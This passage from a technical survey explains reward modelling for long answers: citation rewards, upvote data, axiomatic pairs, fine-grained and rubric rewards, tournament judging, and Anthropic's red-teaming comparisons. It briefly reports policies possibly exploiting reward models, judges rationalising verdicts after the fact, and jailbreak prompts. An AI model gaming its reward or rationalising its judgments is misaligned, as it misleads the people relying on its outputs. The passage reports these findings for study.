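The team also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative when comparing them with the dataset's own answers. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite gave the false answer "wings" and supported it by quoting the company's slogan. Few web pages deny that Red Bull gives people wings, so a system that must quote a source has little material to support a true answer.

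Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's reward encourages a model to choose references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. In a small test on 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, questions that assumed the false belief seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often than neutral or sceptical questions. They suggest debate as a remedy, training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

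Later data on how people vote partly supports the concern. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people comparing the answers of search-assisted chatbots. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the team had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. In a Bradley–Terry model of the votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant citations 0.273. These are correlations, but they suggest that many users do not open the links.

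Other groups of voters respond to citations differently. *SciArena* (2025), which collected researchers' votes on answers about scientific literature, reports a clear preference for relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of those comparisons and found that researchers slightly favoured answers with fewer citations drawn from a wider range of sources. But *OmniScientist* (2025) describes citation counts as having an almost decisive effect on votes about literature reviews. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the number of citations no longer mattered when both answers cited news. Whether a reward model learns to favour irrelevant citations probably depends on whose votes it is trained on.

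### Upvotes as ready-made comparisons

Comparisons that take 10 minutes each are expensive to collect, but forums already hold millions of votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments that reply to the same post. About 21,700 come from ELI5, roughly as many comparisons as WebGPT's labellers produced. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so Stanford's researchers chose pairs in which the later comment had the higher score. They also trained SteamSHP, a 3-billion-parameter reward model, on these pairs and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, and it identified the preferred response 72.8% of the time.

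This rule does not fix every problem with votes. Reddit displays the scores, and a high score attracts more votes. The dataset's documentation also warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources.

Vote counts contain information about how strong a preference is, which a plain better-or-worse label loses. *VPO* (2024) uses the two scores to calculate a target probability, much as Constitutional AI used graded labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) calls vote-based data less useful for modelling general preferences, but *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still trains on Stanford's pairs and measures success with SteamSHP.

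### Six axioms for building pairs

In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, which also contains the 2023 claim about safety reward models, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft report a more basic problem with upvotes. They trained a small reward model on votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and it gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. Because its training data contained only human-written answers, almost all of them on topic, the model had never had to compare a person's writing with a language model's or detect that an answer belonged to another question.

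The team's solution was to construct pairs in which a stated principle determines the better answer. They called these principles axioms:

| Axiom | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The answer with more upvotes | The answer with fewer upvotes |
| Relevance | An answer to the question | An answer to a similar but different question |
| Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer when given relevant web passages | ChatGPT's answer from memory |
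| Truthfulness | ChatGPT's answer, with passages or from memory | The answer with passages after ChatGPT has corrupted its claims |
| Relevant grounding | ChatGPT's answer based on relevant passages | ChatGPT's answer based only on irrelevant passages |
| Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two highest-voted answers | An answer with fewer votes than either |

For the relevance pairs, the team took wrong answers from the ten most similar questions and favoured those with many votes. This meant the reward model could not detect them by poor style and had to rely on whether the answer fitted the question. ChatGPT did not readily write false answers when asked directly, so for the truthfulness pairs the team told it to break a good answer into separate claims, corrupt each claim, and write up the results as fluent text.

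Annotators then compared samples of each type of pair, and the team dropped any type in which annotators chose the intended answer less than 70% of the time. The team dropped the plain groundedness pair, since annotators preferred ChatGPT's answer with web passages to its answer from memory only 57% of the time, probably because ChatGPT already knew enough to answer these questions. Groundedness apparently stayed in the training data through other pairings, such as an answer with passages against the lowest-voted human answer. Annotators also chose the corrupted answer over the accurate one with passages about a quarter of the time. Both versions were fluent, so annotators had little except their own knowledge to tell them apart.

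The reward model was a version of Google's T5 with 220 million parameters. Rosset and colleagues trained it with the kind of loss that OpenAI used to fit the weights of its rules, but with a variable margin λ in place of 1:

loss = max(0, λ − [f(better) − f(worse)])

Here f is the score, and λ is the margin by which the better answer should outscore the other. When both answers have votes, λ is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between their vote counts, so an answer with 100 votes should outscore one with 10 by 1 point, and an answer with 20 votes should outscore one with 10 by 0.3. If the model scores the better answer 0.4 higher in both cases, the loss is 0.6 for the first pair and zero for the second. Answers written by ChatGPT have no votes, so the team fixed λ at 0.25 for pairs that include them, which corresponds to a vote ratio of about 1.8.

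### What the axioms improved

Rosset and colleagues tested the reward models on 500 hard questions, such as how ocean warming affects the metabolism of marine life. They generated answers with several language models, some of which could search the web. They then selected pairs of answers, and at least three people judged each pair. A random choice between the two answers would match the majority of judges 50% of the time.

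| Scorer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 38.3% |
| Upvotes and relevance | 34.2% |
| The above and groundedness | 56.5% |
| The above, truthfulness and relevant grounding | 65.9% |
| All six axioms | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 65.4% |

The reward model trained only on upvotes did worse than chance because its errors were systematic. It gave its highest rankings to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model whose answers GPT-4 ranked last. The largest improvement came when ChatGPT's answers were first added to the training data. The reward model probably improved partly by learning that machine-written text can be good, which has little to do with groundedness.

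The reward model's final lead over GPT-4 is only 1.4 points, and GPT-4 rated 8.9% of the pairs as ties, so which model ranks first may depend on how ties are counted. Matching GPT-4 was still an achievement for such a small model, especially since GPT-4 was given all the answers to a question together, while the reward model scored each one alone.

The results on WebGPT's comparisons were much weaker. The 220-million-parameter model trained on all six axioms chose the labellers' preferred answer 58.1% of the time, compared with 56.7% for always choosing the longer answer. The best 7-billion-parameter version reached 61.3%. A reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, scored 76.5%, although its training data included WebGPT's comparisons. WebGPT's labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, which limits what a scorer can achieve, but the axiomatic models scored well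 below that.

This is probably because the axioms produce pairs with large differences, where one answer addresses the wrong question or is full of corrupted claims. WebGPT's pairs usually contain two relevant answers with references, and they differ more subtly.

Adding an axiom could also undo some of what the model had learned from an earlier one. After training on the first three, the small model scored ChatGPT's answer with passages above its answer from memory in 76.4% of held-out pairs. After training on all six, this fell to 53.4%, but supplying the passages along with the answers raised it to 79.0%. On thoroughness, a 7-billion-parameter version with fixed margins scored ChatGPT's combined answer above the top-voted human answer 99% of the time, while people preferred the combined answer about 80% of the time. With margins based on GPT-4's scores instead, the model's figure fell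 to 59%. The fixed-margin version had probably learned to recognise the style of the combined answers as well as their thoroughness.

Rosset and colleagues used their reward model to guide a research assistant based on Vicuna-13B, an open language model, by ranking its search queries and the passages it found. People preferred the guided answers to Vicuna's unaided ones 59.5% of the time, but at least one rater flagged irrelevant material in 39% of the guided answers, compared with 17% of the unaided ones. The researchers never trained a policy against the reward model, so it is unknown whether a policy would have improved or learned to exploit it.

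### General reward models and judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models mostly score long explanations as one task among many. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, returned to upvotes on a far larger scale. They trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They chose Stack Exchange after a trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. In that trial, the Stack Exchange model scored 84.4 on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. The choice of forum may explain some of the disagreement about whether upvotes generalise.

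More training steadily improved the models' ability to detect factual errors and answers that were off topic or incomplete. It did not improve their predictions of the overall preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues think style partly explains this, because their models relied less on length as training continued while some of the judges still favoured longer answers.

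The team starts from WorldPM and trains it further on ordinary comparisons. They tested this with three datasets, ranging from about 7,000 human comparisons to 800,000 pairs. Starting from WorldPM helped most when there were few comparisons. When they added WorldPM to Qwen's own reinforcement learning process, scores on in-house tests rose by 4% to 8%. Developers can also use newer human comparisons, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers a range of tasks and languages.

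A developer can use a general language model as a judge without any reward training, by prompting it to compare the answers. Hou and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 as judges. They also tested Skywork-Critic-70B, a generative reward model, which is trained to compare answers and gives its verdict in words. They prompted each model to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations, then reply only "A" or "B". None of the models could open the cited sources.

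On the SciArena comparisons, all four models favoured a wide range of sources more strongly than the researchers did. Skywork also penalised answers heavily for citing more. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between an answer's citation count and its rival's lowered that answer's chance of winning by 12.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 among the researchers. The effect was not significant for Gemma or Qwen. A policy trained against Skywork would probably learn to cite less, whether or not its citations were correct. Stronger judges existed by the end of 2026 and may behave differently, but a judge that cannot read the sources still has to guess whether they support the answer.

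### Whether one score can cover usefulness, truth and completeness

The case for a single score is partly practical, because reinforcement learning usually needs one number and labellers' choices between answers determine how much a missing point matters relative to a false one. In WebGPT, these choices were enough to produce a system whose answers labellers preferred to those written by the human demonstrators. Adding detailed ratings did not noticeably improve the reward model's predictions of labellers' choices.

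But accuracy at predicting people's choices measures truthfulness only if people choose the true answer. Rosset and colleagues' annotators missed the corrupted version about a quarter of the time, and GopherCite's raters accepted many false answers because a quotation supported them. WorldPM also suggests that error detection and overall preference are quite different qualities, since only error detection improved.

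Some datasets make the tradeoff explicit, though not necessarily sensible. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes how developers later turned these ratings into comparisons by averaging each answer's scores on four attributes. With scores from 1 to 10, an answer rated 9, 9, 9 and 1 has the same average as an answer rated 7 on everything, even if the 1 is for truthfulness.

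A single score for a whole answer is a reasonable measure of usefulness, because readers can judge that for themselves. It measures completeness less well, since a reader new to a subject may not notice what is missing. It measures truth only as well as labellers can check the answer's claims, and references help them do that only when the sources are reliable.

A single score also does not show what is wrong with an answer. Rosset and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model and suggest that a separate score for each axiom could be more useful. WebGPT's labellers had already marked individual claims as supported or unsupported, but the final reward model did not use those marks. Fine-Grained RLHF, a 2023 method from Wu and colleagues, trains separate reward models on feedback about the parts of an answer.

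## Rewards for the separate parts of a long answer

With a holistic reward, the policy receives one number after the last token of its answer. If one sentence out of ten is false, the number may be lower, but it doesn't show which one. The training algorithm has to infer that by trying many answers and estimating which choices tend to precede low scores, which gets harder as answers get longer. People also find it hard to say which of two answers is better overall when each contains several kinds of error.

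Researchers have split the score for a long answer by marking where each kind of error occurs, checking each factual claim, or grading the answer against a checklist written for the question.

### Marking errors where they occur

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained policies with a method they call Fine-Grained RLHF. Each reward model looks for a single kind of error and scores segments of a fixed type, such as sentences. The policy receives each score at the last token of the segment, so the reward for token t is

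r(t) = Σₖ wₖ · Rₖ(segment ending at t) − β · log[π(t) / π₀(t)]

The sum includes the reward from model k, weighted by wₖ, only if one of that model's segments ends at token t. Most tokens don't end a segment, so they receive only the KL penalty.

The team tried the method on detoxification first, using Perspective API as a ready-made reward model. GPT-2 Large continued web sentences known to provoke toxic text, writing at most 48 tokens. In the holistic version, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the sentence-level version, the team called the API after every sentence and rewarded the change:

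reward for sentence j = toxicity(sentences 1 to j − 1) − toxicity(sentences 1 to j)

If toxicity is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second, and still 0.6 after the third, the second sentence gets a reward of −0.5 and the third gets 0. The rewards for a whole text add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, which differs from the holistic reward only by a constant. The sentence-level version therefore adds no information about the text as a whole, but it assigns the penalty to the sentence that caused it.

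| Method | Toxicity (worst of four samples, averaged) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no further training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| Holistic reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence-level reward also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, though it required more calls to the Perspective API. Perspective supplied both the reward and the test scores, which may exaggerate both drops in toxicity but doesn't explain why one was larger. DExperts reduced toxicity here, which supports the suspicion that its poor result in Faal and colleagues' experiment came from an unfair test.

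### Three reward models for long-form answers

No existing classifier could score explanations in this way, so Wu and colleagues collected new labels. They took questions from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that need a short explanation. They first trained the policy, T5-Large, on 1,000 human-written answers, and gave it passages containing the relevant information. Workers then read its answers to other questions and marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that the passages contradicted or did not support; and missing information.

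Workers often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well about which sentence or part of a sentence contained it. The team chose the segments accordingly:

| Reward model | Segment | Reads the passages? | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Part of a sentence | No | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Facts | Sentence | Yes | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Whole answer | Yes, through its training labels | A score learned from comparisons | 0.3 |

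In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer first says, falsely, that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for the error. The second gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for being correct, and the whole answer gets 0.3 for completeness. The total is 0.9, but the policy still receives a negative reward at the end of the false sentence.

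Since each acceptable segment adds to the total reward, a policy can also raise its reward by writing more acceptable sentences. The relevance model limits this. Without it, the average answer length rose from about 102 to 179, and the policy copied large parts of the passages. Without the facts model, the average length fell to 78, and the policy answered from memory and made up many details. Without the completeness model, answers were concise and accurate but left out relevant information. Developers can choose between these styles by changing the reward models' weights. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average length from 75 to 110 and made answers more factual and complete but less relevant.

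The team compared the fine-grained policy with one trained on the same workers' overall preferences. On 200 test questions, judges found the fine-grained policy's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. They also preferred it overall in 30.5% of cases and preferred the other policy's answer in 24.5%, which is a modest lead, but on the measure that the other policy had been trained on directly.

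The reward models' accuracy may explain why. The completeness model chose the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the overall preference model chose the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, not far above chance. These figures come from different sets of pairs, and some of the overall preferences may have been close to arbitrary. Workers agreed more often about each kind of error than about which answer was better, so the narrower labels were probably easier both to give and to learn.

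Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers. For the 2,800 examples used to train the reward models, that is about 280 hours and $4,600 in pay. WebGPT's comparisons took far longer, 3,600 hours, partly because its workers did not have the passages in front of them. But toxicity had required no new labels, and a new kind of task might need different error types and another round of annotation.

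### Checking claims one at a time

A sentence can still be too large a unit for judging facts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in short biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every one against Wikipedia. The score is a simple proportion:

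factual precision = supported claims / all claims

The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, the second in 1921" makes five claims: her birthplace, her birth year, the two prizes, and the date of the second prize. Only the last is wrong, since she won the chemistry prize in 1911. Four of the five claims are correct, so factual precision is 80%, but a sentence-level label would mark the whole sentence as false.

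By design, the measure counts every claim equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. It counts a claim as supported if the chosen source backs it, whether or not the source is right, and it ignores what an answer leaves out. ChatGPT scored 58% when people checked the claims, which cost about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues then built an automatic version that searches Wikipedia and uses a language model to check each claim. It estimated a model's average score to within 2%, but a reward has to be accurate for individual answers, where errors don't average out.

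Speed was another obstacle to using such scores in reinforcement learning. VeriScore, a later method, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them with Google Search, but it took about two minutes per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta cut this to under five seconds by running VeriScore's steps in parallel. They used 32 graphics processors to check claims, compared with 40 to train the policy and generate its answers.

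They trained Llama-3.1-8B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning now common for language models. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, the reward was

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0]

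The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The Curie sentence gets 4/6, or 0.67, from the first term. The team added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also favours longer answers, since one correct claim earns 0.5 and ten correct claims earn 0.91. Even so, the team found that training a policy on factuality alone can make it write much shorter answers. The detail term is meant to counter this.

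| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The figures are averages over six tests of long answers. With the precision term alone, answers contained fewer claims, about 40 instead of 46, but more of them were supported. Adding the detail term to precision improved both factual measures but made the answers less useful, because the policy added true statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term instead lowered precision by less than two points and produced answers that GPT-4o slightly preferred to the original model's. Chen and colleagues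 chose that version as their main model.

The final test used a different judge and a different version of VeriScore (the original) from those used in training, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned the quirks of its training scorers. But no people checked the answers, and the two versions of VeriScore work in much the same way.

Other teams changed how the claim checks become a reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a binary reward, giving 1 only if the evidence supports everything in the answer. The Curie sentence would get 0, as would a sentence with five false claims. This discards information about how wrong an answer is, but the paper describes the signal as less noisy than a continuous score. The method relies on the KL penalty to preserve the model's other abilities. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both the continuous and the binary reward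 as standard baselines.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes. Nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts, so the method uses a checklist of verified facts that the original model already gets right. A separate reward model estimates whether each claim is true. This avoids slow web searches during training, but the policy earns no recall reward for facts that the original model didn't get right.

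### Checklists written for each question

A rubric reward extends the checklist from facts to anything else an answer should do. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The model that wrote the rubric saw a reference answer and produced 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Another language model then judged the policy's answers. In the version that sums the criteria, the reward is

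R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One question in the dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 and explains the need for caution, but shows no calculation.

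| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the test result as severe | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
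| **Reward** | | **0.51** | **0.49** |

The answer with the dangerous dose scores slightly higher if the judge gives it credit for its calculation. Each criterion is sensible, but adding the scores lets good working make up for bad advice.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This leaves the weighing to the judge and makes the reward harder to inspect, but it produced the best policies overall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors:

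| What the judge saw in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score by about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. Rubrics written by language models were about as useful as the doctors' when the models had a good answer to work from. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise, worked worse than criteria written for each question.

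HealthBench grades with rubrics, which probably favours policies trained with rubrics. The team also tested science policies on multiple-choice questions, which give no such advantage, and found a relative improvement of up to 7% over policies trained using the judge with no rubric. Rubrics can also supplement rewards that check a final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining the two worked better than using either alone.

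### Training deep-research systems

Deep-research systems search for sources over many steps and write long reports with citations. A rubric that a language model writes from memory may miss recent evidence or contain errors. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore based its rubrics on search results and kept changing them during training.

Qwen3-8B was first trained to imitate 16,000 examples of research by GPT-5. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. For most questions, GPT-4.1 wrote initial criteria after reading web search results. At each training step, GPT-4.1 then read several of the model's answers to the same question and added criteria. Some rewarded useful information that one answer had included, and others penalised bad habits such as copying sources word for word. GPT-4.1-mini scored answers 0, 0.5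 or 1 on each criterion.

The list would soon have become too long, so the team removed any added criterion on which all the answers received the same score. Of the rest, they kept only those whose scores varied most. GRPO relies on differences between answers, so a criterion that every answer meets provides no training signal, however important it is. The team kept all the initial criteria throughout.

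Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four tests of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9 and GPT-5 with search scored 65.8, although some of their scores came from samples of only 100 questions. On one test, DR Tulu cost about $0.002 per question, compared with $1.80 for Deep Research. The final training run took 27,000 hours of graphics processor time.

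Shorter experiments tested where the improvement came from. The starting model averaged 54.7. After 500 steps, the average was 56.7 with fixed rubrics based on searches, 55.6 with rubrics written from memory, and 54.8 with one general rubric. Nearly all of this early gain came from a test of scientific literature reviews in which citations count. The other three tests improved clearly only with longer training. Updating the rubrics added up to 2 points more. When the team replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the score after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6, so most of the gain did not depend on a stronger model's judgment.

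Later projects focused on where the criteria come from. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics that agree with people's choices between reports. Agents trained with its rubrics scored higher on DeepResearch Bench, a common test of research reports, than agents trained with GPT-5's rubrics or general rubrics written by people. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) creates research tasks and their rubrics together, because reinforcement learning needs a supply of questions with reliable criteria.

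### Comparing answers in a tournament

A judge that scores answers separately may give eight similar reports the same 7 out of 10, which gives GRPO no training signal. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a judge compare the reports with one another, using a rubric GPT-4o wrote for the question.

In the simplest version, the policy writes eight reports, and the system pairs them at random. The judge picks a winner from each pair, and the winners go on to the next round until one remains. A report gets a point for each win, so the champion gets three points and a report that loses immediately gets none. This takes seven judgments. The system repeats the tournament M times with new pairings, adds up each report's points s, and rescales them:

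R = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

The last part of the reward is a point for correct formatting. Before that point is added, the best report in a group of eight always scores 1 and the worst always scores 0, even if all eight are excellent or all are poor. The team therefore couldn't use the rewards to tell whether the policy was improving, and had to use a separate test.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DR Tulu's questions and tested it on DeepResearch Bench. After one pass through the data, a version trained by comparing reports in three tournaments scored 52.3. A version trained by comparing every possible pair of reports scored 46.3, and the five methods that scored reports separately averaged 39.0. Three tournaments need 21 judgments per question, while comparing every pair needs 28. Training took 68 hours with three tournaments, 89 with every pair, and 11 with separate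 scoring.

The lead was smaller after a second pass. The best tournament version scored 55.1, compared with 50.7 for the best rival, GDPO, which scores reports separately and normalises each criterion before combining them. But the team tried ten tournament versions, which averaged 51.8. Four scored below GDPO, the lowest at 46.0. More tournaments did not reliably help, and most results came from a single training run, so choosing the best of ten probably exaggerates the advantage.

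Evidence from a different judge is stronger. When Qwen3-30B graded policies from the first pass, the four tournament versions tested scored between 38.6 and 43.1, while the best rival scored 35.5. On a separate medical test, however, the best tournament version led the every-pair method by less than a point. A tournament also gives the policy no information about which claim was false or which section was missing, which a rubric could provide.

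### How adding up criteria distorts rankings

The bicarbonate example shows that a weighted sum can reward the wrong answer even when the judge makes no mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in training a model to answer questions about images. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward, so optional extras cannot make up for the failure. Under this rule, the bicarbonate answer with the dangerous dose would get zero, but so would the cautious answer, because the rubric also lists the formula as essential. The rule works only if whoever writes the rubric reserves "essential" for things an answer cannot do without.

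Yu and colleagues also avoid using a judge where they can. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct value, and ordinary code compares the two.

A further distortion comes from unequal gains, where a criterion's gain is the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that meet it and those that don't. To show how this changes a ranking, Fan and colleagues split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

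R(A) − R(B) = base signal + gain imbalance + noise

The base signal is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. The gain imbalance is positive if A meets criteria with unusually large gains, and negative if B does. The noise is the remainder, which exists because the judge's scores vary among responses that meet the same criterion.

Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria with gains of 10, 2 and 2, and the judge gives 0 for any unmet criterion. Response A meets the second and third, and response B meets only the first. A should win because it meets more criteria, but it averages 1.3 and B averages 3.3, so the ranking is wrong even though the judge marked every criterion correctly. The base signal gives A a lead of 1.6, but the gain imbalance shifts the difference by 3.6 in B's favour.

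In tests with Mistral-7B as the judge, the reward ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Importance weights did not reliably help. Replacing equal weights with a benchmark's official ones reduced the number of perfectly ranked groups in four of ten settings. Similarly, Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 38.8% without importance labels and 37.2% with them.

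Fan and colleagues address this problem by clipping extreme scores. For each group of responses, they divide all the judge's scores into a low cluster and a high cluster and find the median of each. They then move any score below the low median or above the high median to that median. If this limited scores in the example to between 0 and 3, A would average 1.3 and B would average 1.0, so A would correctly rank above B.

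With Mistral-7B as the judge, clipping raised the share of groups in perfect order by only about 2 percentage points. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, the share rose from 37.0% to 42.1% on a harder dataset. The effect on training was larger. A policy trained on the plain average of the scores went from 43.3 to 45.8 on a writing test, and one trained on clipped scores reached 52.2. The writing tasks had more than 30 criteria each, so clipping may help less with a rubric of seven items.

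All of these methods assume that the verdict on each criterion is a separate piece of evidence. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write their own criteria, compare two responses on each, and then choose an overall winner. Rewarding the models only for choosing the right winner raised accuracy on the final choice from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on the individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The models seemed to pick a winner first, perhaps from its length or style, and then fill in verdicts to match. The researchers added a second model that judged each criterion without seeing the final choice, and rewarded the first model for agreeing with those judgments. Together with guidance from reference rubrics, this raised accuracy on the criteria to 65.8% and on the final choice to 76.7%.

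## How the training data and objectives differ

Most of the reward models described so far came from separate teams that used different base models and labellers, so differences between them may have little to do with safety or helpfulness. Comparisons are fairer within a project that built both kinds, as Anthropic and DeepMind each did in 2022 and DeepSeek did in 2025.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset

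Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers two tasks: red teaming a language model and asking it for help, for example with a question or a document. At each turn the model generated two replies, and the one the worker picked became part of the conversation. Workers asking for help picked the more helpful and honest reply, and workers red teaming the model picked the more harmful one.

For a single pair, picking the more harmful reply gives the same information as picking the less harmful one. But the choice affects later turns because each conversation continued from the reply the worker picked. Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to improve, while red-teaming conversations, where workers picked the more harmful reply, tended to deteriorate. The team wanted workers to be able to exploit the model's weaknesses fully. It had also tried asking them to provoke harm while picking the less harmful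 reply, but some found this confusing and made errors.

The team collected three batches of comparisons as its assistants improved:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Early assistant, built without a reward model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistants trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | None |

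The helpfulness data contains 118,000 comparisons and the red-teaming data contains 44,000, but the difference in quality probably matters more than the difference in size. Nearly all the red-teaming comparisons involve the weakest assistant, so they include few examples of a capable model handling a harmful request well.

Anthropic selected workers for their writing ability rather than their reliability as judges. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, its researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, probably because training on many people's choices averages out some individual mistakes.

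The team then trained reward models on mixtures of the two kinds of comparison, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. A model trained on only one kind scored far below chance on the other because it had learned a preference that the other group of workers tended to reverse. Large reward models could learn to judge summaries alongside both tasks without losing accuracy, so teaching one model several tasks does not generally cause this conflict.

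A later experiment found a weaker conflict. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) trained new reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic's data. The harmlessness model picked the more helpful reply 49.5% of the time, about chance, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model. When choosing between a safe and an unsafe reply to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the helpfulness model preferred the unsafe reply 52.4% of the time and the harmlessness model 3.7%. In both experiments, training on one half of the data did not teach a model the preferences in the other half. Whether a model learns the opposite preferences seems to depend on the model and the test.

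### What workers chose as harmless

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read 4,200 of the replies that workers had chosen as the less harmful option. Only 11.8% were what Anthropic had wanted, such as a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model produced gibberish, repeated the question or did not understand it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. The researchers labelled each reply themselves, and only once, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the acceptable group would have to be several times larger to make up most of the sample.

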